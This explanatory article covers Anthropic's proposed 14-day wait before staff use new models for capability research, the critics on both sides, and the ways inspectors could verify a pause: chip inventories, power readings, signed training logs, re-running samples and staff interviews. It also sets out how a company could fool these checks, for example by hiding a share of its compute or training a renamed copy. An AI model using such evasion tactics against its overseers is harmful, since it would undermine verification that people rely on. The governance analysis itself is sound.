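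Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait before staff may use its new models for research aimed at making future models more capable, and Amodei said the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). During those two weeks, staff may use a new model for safety and security work.

How much a wait slows a company depends on how often it finishes a better model. If one arrives every 91 days, a 14-day wait keeps the newest model out of capability research for 15% of the time, a 60-day wait for 66% and a 90-day wait for 99%. Under the longest wait, a model could begin work on its successor only a day before that successor was ready. Staff could still use the previous model during the wait, so research would slow down but not stop.

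The wait targets an important cause of rapid progress. According to Freedom Bunker, METR estimated in its heavily redacted November report that AI doing AI research accounted for perhaps 80% of the recent speedup at Anthropic.

Anthropic announced other voluntary steps. According to Parekh, Amodei describes them as experiments rather than permanent commitments. The company has put off pretraining its next model from November until at least January to improve its security and alignment. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It has moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow.

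Outsiders cannot see when Anthropic starts pretraining a model, but they have some independent reason to believe in the delay. Freedom Bunker reports that in late October, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus and described it as a way to protect the model from theft. Investors can sue a company that misleads them in a prospectus, so this disclosure is stronger evidence than an essay. Critics can also use it to argue that Anthropic had delayed the work at least a month before Amodei presented the delay as part of pacing the frontier. He says no safety or security incident caused the delay.

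### Critics who want more, and critics who want less

Several critics think the proposed limits are too weak. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI says nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with many of the principles but doubts that Anthropic will lobby for them. He says the only federal bill the company has supported would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models.

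Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, object to judging models case by case because nobody can reliably predict how dangerous a model will become. They expect companies to continue risky work "but now with a stamp of approval". If they are right, the second and fifth principles would fail even if companies were honest and testers were diligent, but a fixed waiting period would still have some effect.

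The wording is also vague. The speed limit applies to a "significantly" more capable model, and the thresholds call for "matching" gains in safety, though Amodei offers the principles only as an early outline. thezvi supports risk assessments but doubts that any requirement could be written to stop a determined company from gaming it. He points out that Anthropic already has one framework for complying with SB 53 and treats another, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as the real one.

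Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. A temporary halt to all advanced training might be easier to check than a 14-day limit on one use of one model. Inspectors would not have to work out what each run was for, though they would still need to define "advanced".

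Other critics see no need to slow down. President Trump dismissed the September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI, wins", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said AI companies should police themselves without forming a cartel, according to Freedom Bunker. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, worries about the officials who would have the power to stop a model, and expects the largest companies to write the rules in their own favour.

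The most serious argument against the limits is competition from China. An American law would not bind Chinese developers, and Amodei himself writes that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of them. A 90-day wait equals a quarter to a half of that lead. A company would lose less than the full 90 days, since research could continue with older models, but the loss could recur with each generation. In response, Amodei proposes combining the limits with tighter export controls on China.

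### What an inspector could count

Any limit on the pace of development needs something to measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed perplexity, which measures how well a pretrained model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A model that always gives the right word a one-in-eight chance scores 8. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi argues that companies' scores are hard to compare because they divide text into units differently, and that the measure covers only pretraining. OpenAI's own figures show little improvement in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because most of the progress came from later stages of training. Perplexity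 also would not have helped check the summer pauses, which concerned reinforcement learning.

Inspectors could count computation instead. The basic calculation is

operations = chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds,

where utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum speed that it achieves in practice. Take 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40% utilisation. Fourteen days contain 1,209,600 seconds, so the chips perform

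10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 1,209,600 ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

At that rate, they would take about 289 days to reach the 10²⁶ operations at which SB 53 begins to apply.

Suppose the company hides 5% of this work. That is the output of 500 chips, or 2.4 × 10²³ operations in 14 days, about three-quarters of what OpenAI reported using to train GPT-3 in 2020. Over a year, the hidden share would be 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, more than all the chips together perform in two weeks. At the same 5% share, a company with a million such chips could hide a hundred times as much.

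Inspectors could easily overlook 5%. If they know only that utilisation was between 38% and 42%, their estimate of the total is uncertain by 5% either way. South Africa's uranium accounts had the same weakness, because the measurement uncertainty was larger than the amount that mattered.

A limit on computation also becomes less restrictive over time as developers learn to use chips more efficiently. If efficiency doubles in a year, 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations can achieve what took 9.7 × 10²⁴ the year before. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity and quoted by thezvi, thinks such gains account for a very large part of the recent acceleration.

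### Why a total is not enough

Even an exact total would not show what the chips were doing. Suppose 3,000 of the 10,000 chips are working on a reinforcement learning run, and the company announces that it has stopped the run and reassigned the chips to serving customers. If the chips stay equally busy, they will perform 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations in the next 14 days whether or not the announcement is true. Reinforcement learning is especially hard to tell apart from serving customers because much of it also consists of having the model generate answers.

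Inspectors could estimate the customers' share from the amount of text the company processes. Models handle text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. By a common rule of thumb, running a model takes about two operations per token for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) that it uses, while training takes about six. If a model using 100 billion parameters processed 10 trillion tokens for customers in those 14 days, it would need

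2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 2 × 10²⁴ operations,

or about 41% of the total. The company would have to explain the other 59%. To do this calculation, inspectors would need to know the size of the model and the volume of customer traffic, which are both valuable secrets.

### Chips, buildings and electricity

Research on these problems is ahead of practice. In 2026 Charnock and colleagues suggested that embedded evaluators could eventually check whether companies keep promises about pace, but they concentrated on other uses. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) described six largely independent ways to check rules on large-scale AI work. One uses security features built into chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They warned that most of the technology still had to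 be built or tested.

An inventory of chips is the simplest starting point. Inspectors would compare the serial numbers of chips in a company's data centres with its purchase records and, better still, with the sellers' records, which the company does not control. This could expose chips the company bought but left off its list. It would not cover chips rented from a cloud provider unless the provider also reported them.

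Inspectors visiting the data centres could confirm that the chips are where the company says they are. They could also look at the cables, because pretraining a large model usually requires very fast connections between thousands of chips. The cables would be less informative about reinforcement learning, since groups of chips can generate answers fairly independently. Inspectors could not tell which program a chip is running by looking at it.

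Power readings show how busy the chips are. Suppose each chip, with its share of the cooling, uses 1 kilowatt when working and 0.3 when idle. If a company claims that all 10,000 chips are idle but secretly runs 500 of them, power use rises from 3,000 to 3,350 kilowatts, an increase of nearly 12% that a meter should easily detect. If the other 9,500 chips are serving customers, the secret work adds less than 4%, which normal daily changes in demand could hide. Electricity records were more useful in South Africa because inspectors were checking a plant that did only one kind of work.

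Detailed readings of power use might reveal more than totals. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that thousands of chips in a training run can start and stop together, changing a data centre's power use by tens of megawatts. Inspectors could look for this pattern, but a company could hide it by running other work to smooth demand.

### Records of the training itself

Signed training logs would give inspectors evidence about particular runs. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally record a hash of the model they are training. A hash is a short code calculated from the model's parameters. It changes if anyone alters the model, but it doesn't reveal the parameters. A company that hands over its signed hashes every day cannot rewrite them later, on the same principle as the nuclear fuel plants' secure mailbox.

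During a real pause, the model should have the same fingerprint on the first day and the last. But the company could train a copy of the model under another name and leave the original untouched. The logs therefore have to cover every chip that could be used for training, and inspectors need the inventory to know whether any chips are missing from the logs.

Inspectors can test a training log by repeating part of the run. The company provides a saved version of the model, along with the data and settings for the next stretch of training. Inspectors run that stretch and compare their result with the next saved version. If a run has 1,000 stretches and the company has falsified 50, repeating 60 at random gives inspectors a 96% chance of including at least one false stretch, using 6% of the original run's computing. Inspectors have to allow for small differences because chips do not always round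 numbers in the same order. A careful company might exploit that allowance to cheat.

This method tests only runs that the company has declared. It can still help expose a secret run, because a company might hide the computing that run used by overstating how much a permitted one needed. If the company claims that a safety experiment took 10²⁴ operations but repeated samples suggest it took half that, inspectors can ask what the other 5 × 10²³ were used for.

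Staff can explain what a run was for, which meters and fingerprints cannot show. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving evaluators access to meetings and messaging channels as well as interviews and demonstrations. An engineer might mention that a supposed safety experiment was also improving next year's model. But as AI agents do more of the research, fewer employees may know what each run is doing, and inspectors will depend more on the agents' logs.

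The methods differ in how much they reveal and how far anyone has tested them:

| Method | Secrets it could expose | Experience so far |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | The company's total computing capacity and its suppliers | Companies count their own equipment; no known use in checking a pause |
| Data-centre visits | The layout, the network design and the security arrangements | Evaluators have worked in companies' offices; no known visit to check a limit on training |
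| Power readings | How busy the data centre is and perhaps when large runs start | Meters are standard equipment; no known use in checking a pause |
| Signed training logs | The timing of runs and how often the company saves its models | Signed logs are common in computing; Shavit's version was a proposal |
| Re-running samples | The model, its training data and the company's methods | Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) tested a version on small language models in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* |
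| Staff interviews | Anything the employee knows | METR has interviewed staff at Anthropic, but not publicly to check a pause |

Managed access could reduce the exposure. Inspectors could re-run samples on an isolated computer in the company's own building and take away only the result of the comparison. The company would still have to convince them that the result was genuine, for example by letting them bring their own machine and leave it behind afterwards.

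### Checking a 14-day wait

Anthropic's waiting period would be harder to check than a stopped training run, because staff would keep using the new model throughout. Inspectors would have to look at what staff asked it to do. If a safety team asked the model to speed up the team's experiments, the improved code might also speed up the training of the next model. Anthropic could reasonably call this safety work rather than capability research, and a critic could reasonably disagree.

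Inspectors could check a random sample of the requests against the allowed uses if Anthropic had written those down in advance. They would also need to track where the results went, because a researcher could have the model develop an idea in a safety project and pass it to a capability team the same day, without that team using the model.
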